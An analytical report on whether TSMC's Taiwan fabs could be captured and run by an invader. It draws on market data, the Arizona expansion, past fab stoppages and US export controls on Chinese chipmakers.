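# TSMC as a strategic chokepoint: whether its factories could be captured intact, and the case for sabotage as a deterrent

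## How the most advanced chips came to depend on factories in Taiwan

Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) is the world's largest manufacturer of computer chips designed by other companies. Few other factories can make the most advanced chips, and TSMC makes most of them, including the processors that Nvidia sells for training AI systems. Most of TSMC's factories are on Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims as its territory and has not ruled out taking by force. Strategists therefore argue over whether an invading army could capture the factories intact and run them, and whether Taiwan or its partners should commit in advance to wrecking or disabling them so that an invader would have less to gain.

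### How a fab makes a chip

A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, which are thin discs of very pure silicon. Modern wafers are 12 inches (300 mm) across, and one wafer can hold several dozen large chips or many hundreds of small ones.

A chip is built up in patterned layers. To make a layer, a machine coats a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive film. A lithography machine then shines light through or off a mask, a plate that carries the layer's design, to project the pattern onto the film. Each layer needs its own mask and each new chip design needs its own set, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC files for $22.6 billion Texas fab campus with local tax breaks* notes. A liquid dissolves part of the film, and etching tools cut the pattern into the material underneath. Other tools lay down thin films of metal or insulator, fire charged atoms into the silicon to change how it conducts, polish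 the surface flat and wash away particles. The process then repeats for the next layer. An advanced chip needs hundreds of such steps, and the machines depend on plants that supply ultra-pure water, special gases and filtered air.

At the end, testing machines touch each chip with fine electrical probes to find which ones work. Workers then saw the wafer apart and send the good chips for packaging, which mounts each chip on a base that carries power and signals. For an AI processor, packaging also joins the chip to memory and other chips in one unit.

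Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, largely determines whether a fab makes money. Small errors compound. If a process has 500 steps and each step leaves 99.9% of the chips unharmed, about 61% survive to the end. At 99.99% per step, about 95% survive. Much of an engineer's work in a fab is making these small improvements to each step, and it starts years before any customer receives a chip. TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reported a yield of close to 90% on a test memory chip for a process that will not enter volume production until 2028.

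Lithography limits how fine a chip's patterns can be. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (nm), or billionths of a metre, and can print the finest patterns only through repeated exposures, each of which takes time and adds a chance of error. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nm and can print the same patterns in far fewer passes. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes EUV machines.

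### Why so few companies remain

Chipmakers label each generation of manufacturing process with a length, such as 5 nm or 3 nm. The labels once gave the length of part of a transistor, the tiny switch that chips are built from, but they no longer match any dimension on the chip. "Leading-edge" means the newest generations, which at the end of 2026 are 3 nm and 2 nm.

Khan and Flynn (2020), in *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips*, counted the companies that in 2019 had, or planned, the capacity to make chips at each process generation or finer. The count fell from 94 at 180 nm, which reached mass production in 1999, to 36 at 65 nm (2005), 16 at 22 nm (2012), five at 10 nm (2016) and three at 5 nm (2020). Those three were TSMC, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States, though Intel had only plans for 5 nm.

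Cost drove most chipmakers out of leading-edge production. Khan and Flynn put the price of a leading-edge fab at more than $10 billion, with machines accounting for as much as 80% of it. By late 2026 Tom's Hardware estimated that one 2 nm production unit, starting about 20,000 wafers a month, costs $25 billion to $35 billion. The two figures describe plants of different sizes, so they do not give an exact rate of increase, but costs have clearly risen. A company has to sell a very large number of chips to recover that investment before the next generation arrives.

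A chipmaker also has to start early. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, told analysts in July 2026 that developing a new process, building the capacity and bringing it to full output now takes five to seven years. A company that falls behind must therefore pay for several years of catching up while its rival sells the better product.

When Morris Chang founded TSMC in 1987, most chipmakers designed their own chips and made them in their own factories, or fabs. He set up TSMC as a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by others and sells none of its own. This allowed companies to enter the chip market without building a fab, and Nvidia, Apple, AMD and Qualcomm all work this way today. The model also helped TSMC produce in greater volume, because a foundry can pool orders from many customers, including direct competitors, while a company that makes only its own chips is left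 with idle fabs if they sell badly. Making more wafers gives TSMC's engineers more chances to find faults, which improves yield (the share of chips that work) and attracts more customers.

As a result, rivals can hardly match TSMC's spending. Its capital budget for 2026 is $60 billion to $64 billion, roughly five times the 2025 revenue of its nearest competitor, Samsung's foundry division. That division had revenue of $12.6 billion, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, had $9.3 billion, according to figures from the market-research firm TrendForce in Evertiq's *AI demand lifts top foundries' Q4 revenue, Samsung gains share* (2026).

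The fabs are in Taiwan partly because of the cluster of suppliers around them and partly because of government policy. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* describes an industry of more than 300 companies on the island, covering design, masks, fabrication, packaging and testing. Mickle reported in *The looming Taiwan chip disaster that Silicon Valley has long ignored*, a New York Times investigation published in February 2026, that an unofficial government rule requires TSMC to put its newest technology on the island first. Mickle also noted that chipmaking is concentrated in Hsinchu, next to the beaches that would best suit an amphibious landing.

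### TSMC's share of the market

Two figures circulate for TSMC's dominance, roughly 70% and roughly 90%, and they measure different things.

The lower figure is TSMC's share of foundry revenue, which TrendForce put at a record 72.5% for April to June 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung had 5.9% and SMIC 5.4%, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2*. TrendForce's full-year figures for TSMC are 64.4% in 2024 and 69.9% in 2025. Counterpoint put TSMC's share at 73% for the same quarter of 2026, according to *純晶圓代工 台積電連連稱霸！連續兩季拿下73%市占率*, a report in the Taiwanese newspaper UDN. Taiwan's total share is larger because the island has other foundries. *Taiwan at the Core* (Tung, 2026) puts it at over 78%.

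These percentages are shares of revenue, and TSMC charges high prices for its newest processes, so its share of wafers is lower. They also exclude chips that companies make for themselves, such as Intel's processors, and nearly all memory chips.

The higher figure covers only advanced chips. Kumar (2026), in *Why chips have become the world’s most contested resource*, writes that TSMC makes more than 90% of them. Mickle gives 90% for Taiwan. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said 97% in January 2026, which Mickle considered slightly above industry estimates. The 90% figure is best read as a rough magnitude, because the people who quote it seldom define "advanced". TSMC defines it as 7 nm or smaller. Such chips brought in 79% of its wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Toyo Keizai's *半導体TSMCの売上高が予想上限を超え､10～12月期も2桁増収へ*, a Japanese business report. The 2 nm process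 accounted for 8%, 3 nm for 33%, 5 nm for 28% and 7 nm for 10%.

TSMC has competitors at this level, but they cannot yet replace its volume. Samsung was shipping 2 nm products by the end of 2025, and Intel has begun mass production of its newest process, 18A, in Arizona. But in mid-2026 Counterpoint's analysts still listed better 2 nm yield among Samsung's main goals, and Mickle reported that Intel and Samsung had struggled to find customers for their American plants.

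### AI chips and the Arizona fabs

AI has increased the dependence. Nvidia owns no fabs, and TSMC makes its AI processors, mostly in Taiwan. TSMC also makes the AI chips that Google designs for its own data centres. Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press that by February 2026 Nvidia was about to overtake Apple as TSMC's biggest customer. High-performance computing, which includes AI processors, supplied 68% of TSMC's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, against 21% for smartphones. Wei told analysts that almost all the central processors used alongside AI chips, whatever their design, also come from TSMC's customers. Mickle describes one exception, Tesla, which signed a deal with Samsung in July 2025 for chips from a plant in Texas, partly because Elon Musk was worried about an attack on Taiwan.

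TSMC's main project outside Asia is in Phoenix, Arizona, where its planned investment reached $265 billion in July 2026. Most of that money will pay for fabs that do not exist yet. The table shows where the project stood in late 2026, based on *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026), Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026), and an earlier Focus Taiwan report.

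| Arizona fab | Process | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 4 nm | In volume production; commercial output began in the fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Second | 3 nm | Building complete, machines due from the fourth quarter of 2026, volume production due in the third quarter of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm | Under construction, machines due from September 2027 |
| Fourth | – | Site preparation had begun by July 2026 |

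At the end of 2026, TSMC had one working fab in Arizona. Its 4 nm process belongs to the 5 nm family, two generations behind the 2 nm process that TSMC had been running at high volume in Taiwan for a year. TSMC eventually wants a "gigafab" cluster in Arizona, meaning one that produces more than 100,000 wafers a month, according to SemiWiki's *World's top chipmaker plans to secure land in Arizona beyond $165bn investment*. It has also applied for a tax break on a possible campus in Texas, but it has not committed to building the site, which would not start commercial production until 2031. Meanwhile, the company is building 13 leading-edge and packaging plants in Taiwan.

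TSMC's first Arizona fab makes Nvidia's Blackwell processors, which are among the most important chips for AI, but it cannot finish them. The Daily Upside's *TSMC Considers New Plant in Lone Star State* reports that the vast majority of Arizona's chips travel to Taiwan for packaging, and that TSMC hopes to have its advanced packaging process running in Arizona by 2029. Until that process is running, the loss of Taiwan would also leave most of the advanced chips that TSMC makes in America unfinished.

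Buyers have had reasons to keep relying on Taiwan. Chips from the American plants cost over 25% more and lagged a generation behind Taiwan's. TSMC expects its overseas fabs to reduce its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first, and by 3 to 4 points later. It also had to train a new workforce in its engineers' skills. American officials gave chip executives classified briefings about the danger to Taiwan in 2021 and 2023, but according to Mickle few significant orders followed. Bill Wiseman of the consulting firm McKinsey told Mickle that executives reasoned that losing Taiwan's chips would hurt every competitor equally, so no single company gained by paying for protection. Even with $200 billion of planned spending on American plants, the industry association SEMI expects the United States to have only about 10% of world chip production in 2030, much the same as in 2020.

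### Estimates of what the world would lose

The most detailed estimate to reach the public comes from a confidential McKinsey study. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, urged chip companies to examine their exposure to Taiwan, and their trade body, the Semiconductor Industry Association, commissioned the study. Four years later, Mickle reported McKinsey's estimates. If companies could get no chips from the island, American economic output would fall by 11%, or $2.5 trillion, about twice the damage of the 2008 recession. China's would fall by 16%, or $2.8 trillion, which may be because China assembles a large part of the world's electronics. Many of the largest American technology companies held enough chips to operate for several months before their businesses broke down.

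It is hard to say how far to trust these numbers. McKinsey assumed a complete stop, and Mickle's account does not say how long it would last or how quickly other makers could fill the gap. The study's sponsors also had a stake in the answer, since Congress was then considering some $50 billion in subsidies for chip companies, although the association's decision to keep the study private makes it less likely that it was meant for lobbying. The figures are also old. TSMC had no working fab in Arizona in 2022, and the one it has now would slightly reduce the damage. But AI accounts for far more of the American economy today, which would probably increase the damage by more than the Arizona fab would reduce it.

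Bloomberg Economics, a research service, estimated that a conflict over Taiwan would cost the world economy more than $10 trillion. That estimate covers more than the loss of chips, because a war would block shipping lanes and break off trade between China and its largest customers even if every fab survived. It also differs from the similar figure in the McKinsey study, which says that Taiwan's chips "enabled" about $10 trillion of the world's output. McKinsey's figure counts economic activity that relies on the chips in some way, and only part of that activity would vanish without them.

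Both estimates are of limited use to anyone deciding whether to wreck the fabs during an invasion, because neither separates the loss from destroying them from the harm the war had already done. If fighting or a blockade had already stopped the fabs, the additional loss would come mainly from the years spent rebuilding them.

### The silicon shield

The size of these losses has persuaded many people that Taiwan's chips protect it. The journalist Craig Addison named this idea the silicon shield. In *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China*, published in the International Herald Tribune, Addison (2000) wrote that Taiwan had become the third-largest producer of information technology hardware, after the United States and Japan. He argued that an attack would cut off much of the world's supply and wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies. The United States had never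 promised to defend Taiwan, but Addison thought its reliance on the island made intervention "highly probable". He compared this to the 1991 Gulf War, which he thought had more to do with Kuwait's oil than its freedom.

Addison was writing about an industry of computer assemblers as much as chipmakers, and named Acer and Quanta alongside TSMC. The argument now focuses on advanced chips and also covers China's own needs. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, told CBS in 2021 that the world would not let a war happen in the region because every country would lose, the Taipei Times reported. A year later he told CNN that TSMC's importance to the Chinese economy was a deterrent, according to the Taipei Times (2022).

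Strategists distinguish two ways of deterring an attack, and the idea of a silicon shield combines them. Deterrence by denial discourages an attack by making it likely to fail. Missiles on Taiwan's coast that could sink a landing fleet are an example. Deterrence by punishment discourages an attack by threatening harm that would outweigh the gains even if the attack succeeded. A threat to cut off all trade with China after an invasion is an example. Addison's expectation that American forces would come to Taiwan's aid is mainly a claim about denial, while Liu's point about the Chinese economy concerns punishment.

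Each half has met objections. A commentator in the Taipei Times (2025) called the shield a myth, arguing that Washington has wanted to keep Taiwan out of Communist hands since 1945, while the island has been a semiconductor power for two decades at most. Chips therefore cannot explain the earlier American support. This is a fair reply to Addison, who suggested that when the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups towards Taiwan during Chinese missile tests in 1996, it was warning against any disruption of the island's exports. The objection does not rule out that chips strengthen American resolve now, when the stakes are much larger.

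At the White House in the autumn of 2021, American chip executives doubted that Xi Jinping, China's leader, would attack Taiwan, because doing so would damage his own economy. After Russia invaded Ukraine, Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, replied that Russia had just shown that a government will accept heavy economic losses to take territory. One case does not settle what China would do, but it is evidence against assuming that a 16% loss of output would be certain to deter it.

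China's loss in the McKinsey study results from a complete stop in supply. If China instead captured the fabs undamaged and kept them running, it would avoid some of that loss and gain control over chips its rivals need. The shield would then protect Taiwan less, and the fabs would give China another reason to invade.

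## When chip factories stop: earthquakes, power cuts and bad chemicals

Whether China would gain from capturing the fabs depends on whether it could run them. In a July 2022 interview for CNN's *Fareed Zakaria GPS* (2022), TSMC's Mark Liu argued that it could not. "Nobody can control TSMC by force," he told the program, because an invasion would leave the factories unable to operate. He said they depend on a real-time connection with Europe, Japan and the United States for materials, chemicals, spare parts and software diagnosis by engineers. Taiwan's economy minister, Wang Mei-hua, told reporters that his comments were correct, according to the Taipei Times.

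Liu had an obvious reason to want Beijing to believe this, and nobody can check his prediction directly because no army has ever captured a leading-edge fab. But fabs have stopped for other reasons, and their owners have reported what the stoppages cost and how long recovery took. Those reports give evidence of how easily a fab stops and what it takes to restart one.

### What a fab needs every day

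A fab needs a constant supply of electricity, water and gas. NXP, a Dutch chipmaker with two fabs in Austin, Texas, has written that a fab without these utilities cannot maintain even its basic safety systems. An interruption of a fraction of a second makes the systems pause, and staff then have to recheck the equipment and the wafers.

Electricity runs the fab's machines and the pumps and air filters of the cleanroom, the sealed hall where the machines stand. NXP keeps its cleanrooms within one degree of a set temperature. The fab washes wafers between steps with water purified far beyond drinking quality, and uses nitrogen to keep air and moisture away from them. Large tanks on the site hold the chemicals and other gases. The tanks need power even when the fab isn't making anything, because staff have to keep the contents stable.

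A fab can replace some of these supplies for a while. When NXP lost almost all its natural gas in February 2021, it switched to diesel, and it had plans to generate its own nitrogen or use stored liquid nitrogen. But its backup generators powered only the chemical tanks and safety systems, not production.

TSMC faces the same dependence on a larger scale. In its annual report for 2024, TSMC acknowledged that outages, dips and surges on the Taiwanese grid had sometimes interrupted its operations, and that it could not reliably fill orders without steady power. It prepares for drought by saving and recycling water and running exercises to test its response, but it can do less about fuel. Taiwan imports nearly all the fuel for its power stations, and its stock of natural gas, the main fuel, would last for days rather than months.

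A fuel shortage would hurt Taiwan under siege more than it would hurt a captor afterwards. After the fighting, China could ship in coal and gas and repair the grid, but it would have more trouble replacing the items on Liu's list, which come from companies in countries that might refuse to sell.

### Six stoppages compared

The table compares six stoppages between 2018 and 2025. TSMC's losses from the first two come from its annual report for 2019. Its losses from the earthquakes come from its report for 2024 and are given after insurance payments. The figure for Yokkaichi, a memory-chip site in Japan, comes from *Western Digital* (Shilov, 2019), a report for the technology site AnandTech. It covers only the company Western Digital, which ran the fabs jointly with Toshiba Memory. The figures for Samsung come from Data Center Dynamics, a trade publication.

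| Stoppage | Cause | Time to recover | Reported loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC, August 2018 | Computer virus | Three days | NT$2.6 billion (about $84 million) |
| TSMC, January 2019 | Contaminated chemical | No shutdown; replacement wafers due in the next quarter | NT$3.4 billion (about $110 million) |
| Yokkaichi, June 2019 | Power cut of 13 minutes | More than six weeks for nearly all production lines | Up to $339 million for Western Digital |
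| Samsung in Austin, February 2021 | Loss of power and water in a winter storm | More than a month | 300–400 billion won ($270–360 million) |
| TSMC, April 2024 | Earthquake of magnitude 7.2 | Three days | NT$3 billion (about $93 million) |
| TSMC, January 2025 | Earthquake of magnitude 6.4 | A few days | NT$5.3 billion (about $161 million) |

TSMC recovered within days from the virus and both earthquakes, and its fabs kept their power in both earthquakes. The two sites that lost power took more than a month to recover. TSMC's skill and preparation may explain part of the difference, but the damage also differed. A stoppage can spoil the wafers in process, put machines out of adjustment, or break the machines and the building, and each takes a different length of time to recover from.

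### Unfinished wafers

An earthquake or power cut first damages the unfinished wafers in a fab. Each wafer spends weeks or months going through the hundreds of steps of an advanced process, so a large fab holds tens of thousands of them at different stages. When machines stop partway through a step, they can leave a film too thin or a pattern slightly out of place. Wafers that then wait too long for their next step can also collect moisture or dust. Engineers can rarely undo a half-finished step, so they scrap many of the wafers. The damage is done within minutes, even if the power returns quickly.

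The Yokkaichi power cut on 15 June 2019 lasted 13 minutes and hit all five fabs making memory chips there. Western Digital (2019) expected to lose about 6 exabytes of flash memory, enough for six million one-terabyte drives. That total combines the wafers ruined on the day with the output lost during the recovery.

TSMC scrapped wafers after both earthquakes but has not published how many. The weaker earthquake, in January 2025, cost more. The Taipei Times explained that it hit fabs in the Southern Taiwan Science Park, a major site for 3 nm and 5 nm chips. Wafers made with these processes sell for much more than those made with older ones. Even so, the loss was about 0.6% of TSMC's revenue for the quarter.

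In the contamination case, the fab kept running while a bad batch of photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography, spoiled its wafers. TSMC (2019) found that the batch contained an abnormally treated component, which had created a foreign polymer. Nobody caught this when the batch arrived, and engineers at Fab 14B in Tainan discovered the problem only on 19 January 2019, after yields on 12 nm and 16 nm wafers had drifted from normal. According to bit-tech's *TSMC warns of £426m hit from Fab 14B yield issue* (2019), TSMC first estimated that the batch had affected 10,000 wafers and hoped to save some of the chips. It later scrapped more than it had planned but did not give a number.

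The Taipei Times (2019) reported that the supplier had a good record, and TSMC knew its own process better than anyone. A captor cut off from Japanese or American chemicals would have to find new suppliers for many materials at once, and would risk a similar fault with every replacement. Any fault would also be harder to trace, because several materials would have changed together.

Ruined wafers are expensive, but a working fab soon replaces them. The bad photoresist cut TSMC's revenue for the first quarter of 2019 by about $550 million, and the company expected to earn the same amount back in the second quarter by remaking the wafers. This is why its final loss was only about a fifth as large. After the April 2024 earthquake, TSMC (2024) reported quarterly revenue of $20.82 billion, above the $20.4 billion top of its expected range. In February 2025 the company warned that the second earthquake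 would push revenue towards the bottom of its expected range of $25 billion to $25.8 billion, but TSMC (2025) reported $25.53 billion, slightly above the middle.

An invader should therefore expect to lose most of the wafers in process, perhaps a few months of output. That would hurt the rest of the world at once, but it would not stop the invader from making new wafers if it could still run the machines.

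### Putting the machines back in adjustment

A machine undamaged by a stoppage can still be unusable until someone adjusts it. Advanced chip patterns leave almost no room for error, so a slight shift in a lens or a few stray particles can ruin every wafer the machine processes. After a stoppage, staff have to restart each machine, test it and approve it for production.

NXP has given the fullest public account of this work. Each of its Austin fabs has just under 1,000 machines. Staff restarted the machines only after checking that the building was safe, which included several days of testing the air for gases. They then checked each machine for particles a thousandth of the width of a human hair. A single particle could lead to a long search for its source. Powering up the machines took many days, and making them ready for production took several more.

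TSMC recovered much faster after the earthquake of 3 April 2024, the strongest in Taiwan for 25 years. It evacuated some fabs and briefly halted production. More than 70% of its machines were running again within 10 hours, and all of them by the end of the third day, according to TSMC's *Q1 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2024). The company credited its long experience and regular drills.

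The suppliers may have mattered most for lithography. Wccftech's *TSMC Keeps 2024 Revenue Guidance Unchanged After Taiwan Earthquake* (2024) relayed a Taiwanese newspaper's report that lithography machines take longer to calibrate than other equipment because the work requires suppliers with advanced instruments. The newspaper quoted unnamed industry insiders, so this is weaker evidence than a company statement. If the report is right, TSMC needs outside help to bring its most important machines back into use, even when they are undamaged.

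In August 2018, a virus stopped machines at TSMC without any physical shock. Staff made a mistake while installing software for a new machine, and the virus spread when they connected the machine to the company's network. By the afternoon of 5 August, less than two days after the outbreak, TSMC had about 80% of the affected machines working again (TSMC, 2018). The rest followed the next day. The company made up about 75% of the affected shipments before the quarter ended (TSMC, 2018). TSMC knew which machines the virus had reached and could correct its own software, but an occupier might not have the passwords or the people who knew the system.

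Recovery takes much longer after a loss of power, and a longer cut doesn't necessarily mean a longer recovery. Two weeks after Yokkaichi lost power for 13 minutes, some of the fabs had still not returned to normal, according to TrendForce's *Toshiba Recovering Slower Than Expected from the Power Outage* (2019). Nearly all the lines were back at the end of July. Samsung's plant in Austin lost its utilities for far longer but recovered in roughly the same time.

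Advance warning probably helped Samsung. The local utility told the company a blackout was coming, so the shutdown was partly planned, according to EMSNow's *Blackouts Affecting Samsung’s Texas-Based Line S2 Fab*. Han Seung-hoon, a senior vice president at Samsung's foundry business, told investors that the warning had given the company time to prepare and that the plant had returned to normal sooner than expected, ChannelNews' *Texas Power and Water Outages Cost Samsung Over $347 Million* reported. The storm still affected about 71,000 wafers. The plant reached 90% of capacity by the end of March, about six weeks after the shutdown, according to SamMobile.

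It normally takes about a week to shut down a fab safely and two more to restart it. On 15 February 2021, NXP had only a few hours to stop both fabs and send home everyone except about 20 people at each site. Utilities returned in late February, and more staff went back into the cleanrooms on 27 February. In mid-March the company was still checking that the buildings were safe.

A captor might be less careful than NXP, which makes parts for cars and medical devices, where a faulty chip can injure someone. If it badly wanted chips, it might accept many bad ones. But it could not skip much of the work, because errors accumulate over hundreds of steps. If poorly adjusted machines spoiled 1% of the chips at each of 500 steps, fewer than 1% would work at the end.

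### Damage to machines and buildings

Lasting damage is less common than either of the other losses. Engineers design the machines to stop safely, and TSMC anchors its equipment and mounts some of it on systems that absorb shaking. In April 2024 it reported no structural damage and no harm to its "critical tools", including every EUV machine. But it told Fortune (2024) that the earthquake had damaged a "small number" of machines, so "critical tools" evidently left out some equipment. Its annual report also lists damage to buildings and machinery from the 2024 and 2025 earthquakes. Nevertheless, TSMC resumed normal production within a few days in 2025 as well, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Expects Q1 Revenue at Lower End of Guidance due to Earthquake* (2025).

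Loss of power did more harm. The Yokkaichi cut damaged wafers and production equipment, and Western Digital reported that it also affected the buildings' systems. In Austin, the cold did much of the damage. Without heating, the temperature in NXP's fabs fell far below what the equipment was meant to tolerate, and copper pipes burst. The storm also wrecked parts of the air-handling system that the builders had expected to last as long as the fab. Workers had to cut these parts out, remove part of the roof, and lower in replacements by crane, some with less than 12 inches to spare.

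The Austin shutdown suggests that a fab left idle without power for weeks can deteriorate even if nobody attacks it. Pipes and ventilation may be damaged as well as machines, although Taiwan is too warm for pipes to freeze. NXP limited the harm by keeping a crew on site day and night, with cots and fuel for the generators. During an invasion, the crew might leave, and the fuel might run out or go to the army.

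### How far the stoppages support Liu's claim

Strong evidence supports the first half of Liu's claim, that a seizure by force would stop the fabs. A 13-minute power cut halted five fabs, and one badly installed machine spread a virus through several of TSMC's. An invasion would probably interrupt power, shipping and staffing together, and for longer than any of these accidents did.

His second point, that an invader could never make the fabs work again, goes further than the evidence. All the fabs in these cases restarted, including those that had been completely shut down for days. The cases suggest that an invader who kept the workforce and the foreign suppliers could restore an undamaged fab within weeks or a few months.

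But every owner had its own records, a full staff who already knew the machines, and suppliers who could provide whatever was missing. These cases don't show how long recovery would take without these resources. They are also weak evidence about the newest fabs. The sites in Japan and Texas that lost power made memory chips or used older processes, and had no EUV machines. TSMC's leading-edge fabs have stopped only for days, with electricity and water still available. A 2 nm fab that had gone without power for a month would be harder to restart than any fab on record.

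The published recovery times may also be optimistic, since chipmakers want to reassure customers and investors. TSMC's later revenue fits its account of quick recoveries, but the company earned that revenue in peacetime, when suppliers were competing for its business. Liu's prediction therefore depends less on how fragile the fabs are than on whether a captor could get foreign parts and service, and whether the engineers would work for the captor.

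## Chinese chipmakers cut off from foreign machine suppliers

If a captured fab cannot run without foreign parts and service, the countries that supply them could stop it without sabotage by withholding them. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Threatening to Destroy TSMC Is Unnecessary and Counterproductive* (May 2023), David Sacks, a specialist on China and Taiwan (not the investor of the same name who advised President Trump on AI), argued that the United States could make Taiwan's fabs inoperable for China "without even using physical force" by barring American companies from supporting them.

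Sacks drew on Chris Miller's book *Chip War*, which places the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA among the few whose machines have no substitute. These machines include tools that lay down extremely thin films and tools that find defects a few nanometres wide. Sacks wrote that without such suppliers, the captured firms could not maintain their existing equipment, let alone keep up with competitors.

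Falling behind competitors would take years, while losing the ability to maintain machines could stop a fab much sooner. Sacks did not say how long either would take. The timing matters because an invader would have more reason to want the fabs if it expected them to run well for five years rather than five weeks.

### A theory of what conquest can capture

In *Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026, Review of International Political Economy), Phuong Pham and Melle Scholten use similar reasoning in a general theory of when trade prevents war. They argue that trade within complex supply chains should discourage war more than other trade does, because an invader can take a factory but not the foreign suppliers it depends on.

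In *The Chain of Peace*, an essay for the website War on the Rocks, Pham and Scholten (2026) compare chips with oil. Japan gained oil when it seized Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War, but a captured foundry would still need lithography machines from the Netherlands, speciality chemicals from Japan and design software from the United States. If TSMC could make its best chips with Taiwanese inputs alone, they write, the incentives would favour a Chinese invasion. They therefore prefer the term "silicon testudo", after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together, to "silicon shield".

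Pham and Scholten tested the theory with a qualitative comparative analysis of international crises. Researchers who use this method record which conditions were present in each case, then look for combinations that regularly go with an outcome, here the escalation of a crisis. If crises rarely escalated when both sides relied on the same complex supply chain, for example, that would support the theory. Pham and Scholten conclude that such supply chains promote peace on the whole, and that moving production home can unintentionally endanger it. Their method does not measure how much a shared supply chain reduces the risk of war.

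A case study of chips and relations between Taipei, Beijing and Washington illustrates the theory. But no past crisis included an attempt to capture a leading-edge fab, so applying the theory to Taiwan depends more on reasoning about supply chains than on the historical record. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in such comparisons, because companies prefer to build supply chains between countries they expect to stay at peace.

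Pham and Scholten do not claim that supply chains rule out a war over Taiwan, and they expect the deterrent effect to be strongest against a full invasion and weaker against a blockade. The theory also requires China's leaders to believe that a captured fab would be of little use. That belief probably depends partly on what happened to Chinese chipmakers that lost foreign help.

### Chinese fabs that lost foreign help

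Fujian Jinhua, a state-backed company, was preparing to mass-produce memory chips when the US Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in October 2018, which meant American companies needed a licence to sell it controlled technology. The department acted after the American chipmaker Micron accused Jinhua of using stolen designs. American toolmakers withdrew their engineers, and Jinhua's plans for mass production stalled. A US court acquitted Jinhua of the criminal charges in 2024, as Pham and Scholten mention, but by then it had lost more than five years.

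Jinhua is the clearest case of a cut-off working quickly, but its situation differed from that of a captured TSMC fab. Jinhua's fab was new, and it lost its suppliers while it still needed them to install its machines and bring them up to standard. An invader in Taiwan would find machines that had already made millions of chips, and records of the settings that worked. Jinhua is therefore better evidence of whether a captor could build or expand a fab than of whether it could keep an existing one running. China also had few alternatives at the time. The brokerage Bernstein estimates that local suppliers' share of chipmaking-tool sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to the Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*, a reprint from The Economist.

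In October 2022 the United States imposed a broader cutoff, barring American citizens, residents and companies from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. American toolmakers pulled their staff out of Chinese fabs, including those of Yangtze Memory, which makes flash memory. Yangtze Memory was a closer test of Sacks's argument because its fabs were already running.

Yangtze Memory kept developing chips after losing its American engineers, though the loss may have slowed it down. Four years later, American senators were still worried enough about its advanced chips to name it in a bill alongside Huawei and SMIC (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*).

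However, the withdrawal was incomplete. The rules applied to Americans, so ASML's Dutch and Chinese engineers could still service its lithography machines. Chinese companies could also keep buying many foreign tools. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, a report by the US House Select Committee on the CCP, found that some advanced DUV machines were off limits only to particular Chinese chipmakers. ASML sold most of its immersion DUV machines, the more advanced kind, to China in 2024.

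### SMIC's advanced chips

SMIC, China's largest foundry, is often cited as proof that Chinese engineers can manage without the best foreign machines. It has never received an EUV machine, and has made 7 nm-class chips for Huawei on ASML's DUV machines for years, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind*. It does this through repeated exposures, or multi-patterning. It now makes Huawei's Ascend 950 AI processor on DUV machines.

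Multi-patterning leaves many of SMIC's chips defective. The Hindustan Times article cites an estimate by industry insiders that only about 40% of the chips work, compared with the usual 80%. If that is right, SMIC needs twice as many wafers to make the same number of working chips, and each wafer takes longer because of the extra exposures. If processing a wafer costs SMIC at least as much as it costs a rival, each working chip would cost at least twice as much. But yield also depends on a chip's size and design, so a single figure for all advanced chips is only a rough guide.

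China's government may be willing to pay this price. The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reports that some American experts believe multi-patterning could give China millions of advanced chips. But David Dai, an analyst at Bernstein, thinks Chinese chipmakers cannot shrink their chips any further with their current tools. According to *ASML’s Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography and the Limits of Reverse Engineering in China* (Gilli, Gilli and colleagues, 2026), ASML's machines currently have no alternative for chips at 5 nm and below.

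SMIC's engineers have got far more out of foreign machines than outsiders expected, but they have done it while the manufacturer supplied parts and repairs. Their success is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears that a fab could withstand a supply cut-off. One estimate puts the DUV machines in Chinese fabs at 340 or more, over twice as many as when 2023 ended, and ASML still services many of them. An invader of Taiwan would have better machines but none of that support if the suppliers refused to provide it.

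### What keeps an EUV machine running

The loss of support would probably affect EUV machines most. Each is about the size of a school bus and contains more than 100,000 components from about 5,000 suppliers. Counting the parts inside its subsystems, the total is about 700,000. Gilli and colleagues estimate that a machine costs about $180 million, or $380 million for the newest type.

The machine first has to make its own light. A laser hits droplets of molten tin about 50,000 times a second. Each hit turns the tin into plasma, a gas of charged particles some forty times hotter than the surface of the sun, which gives off light of the right wavelength. The light source uses up tin as it works, and debris gradually dirties the mirror that collects the light, so the source needs regular cleaning and replacement parts.

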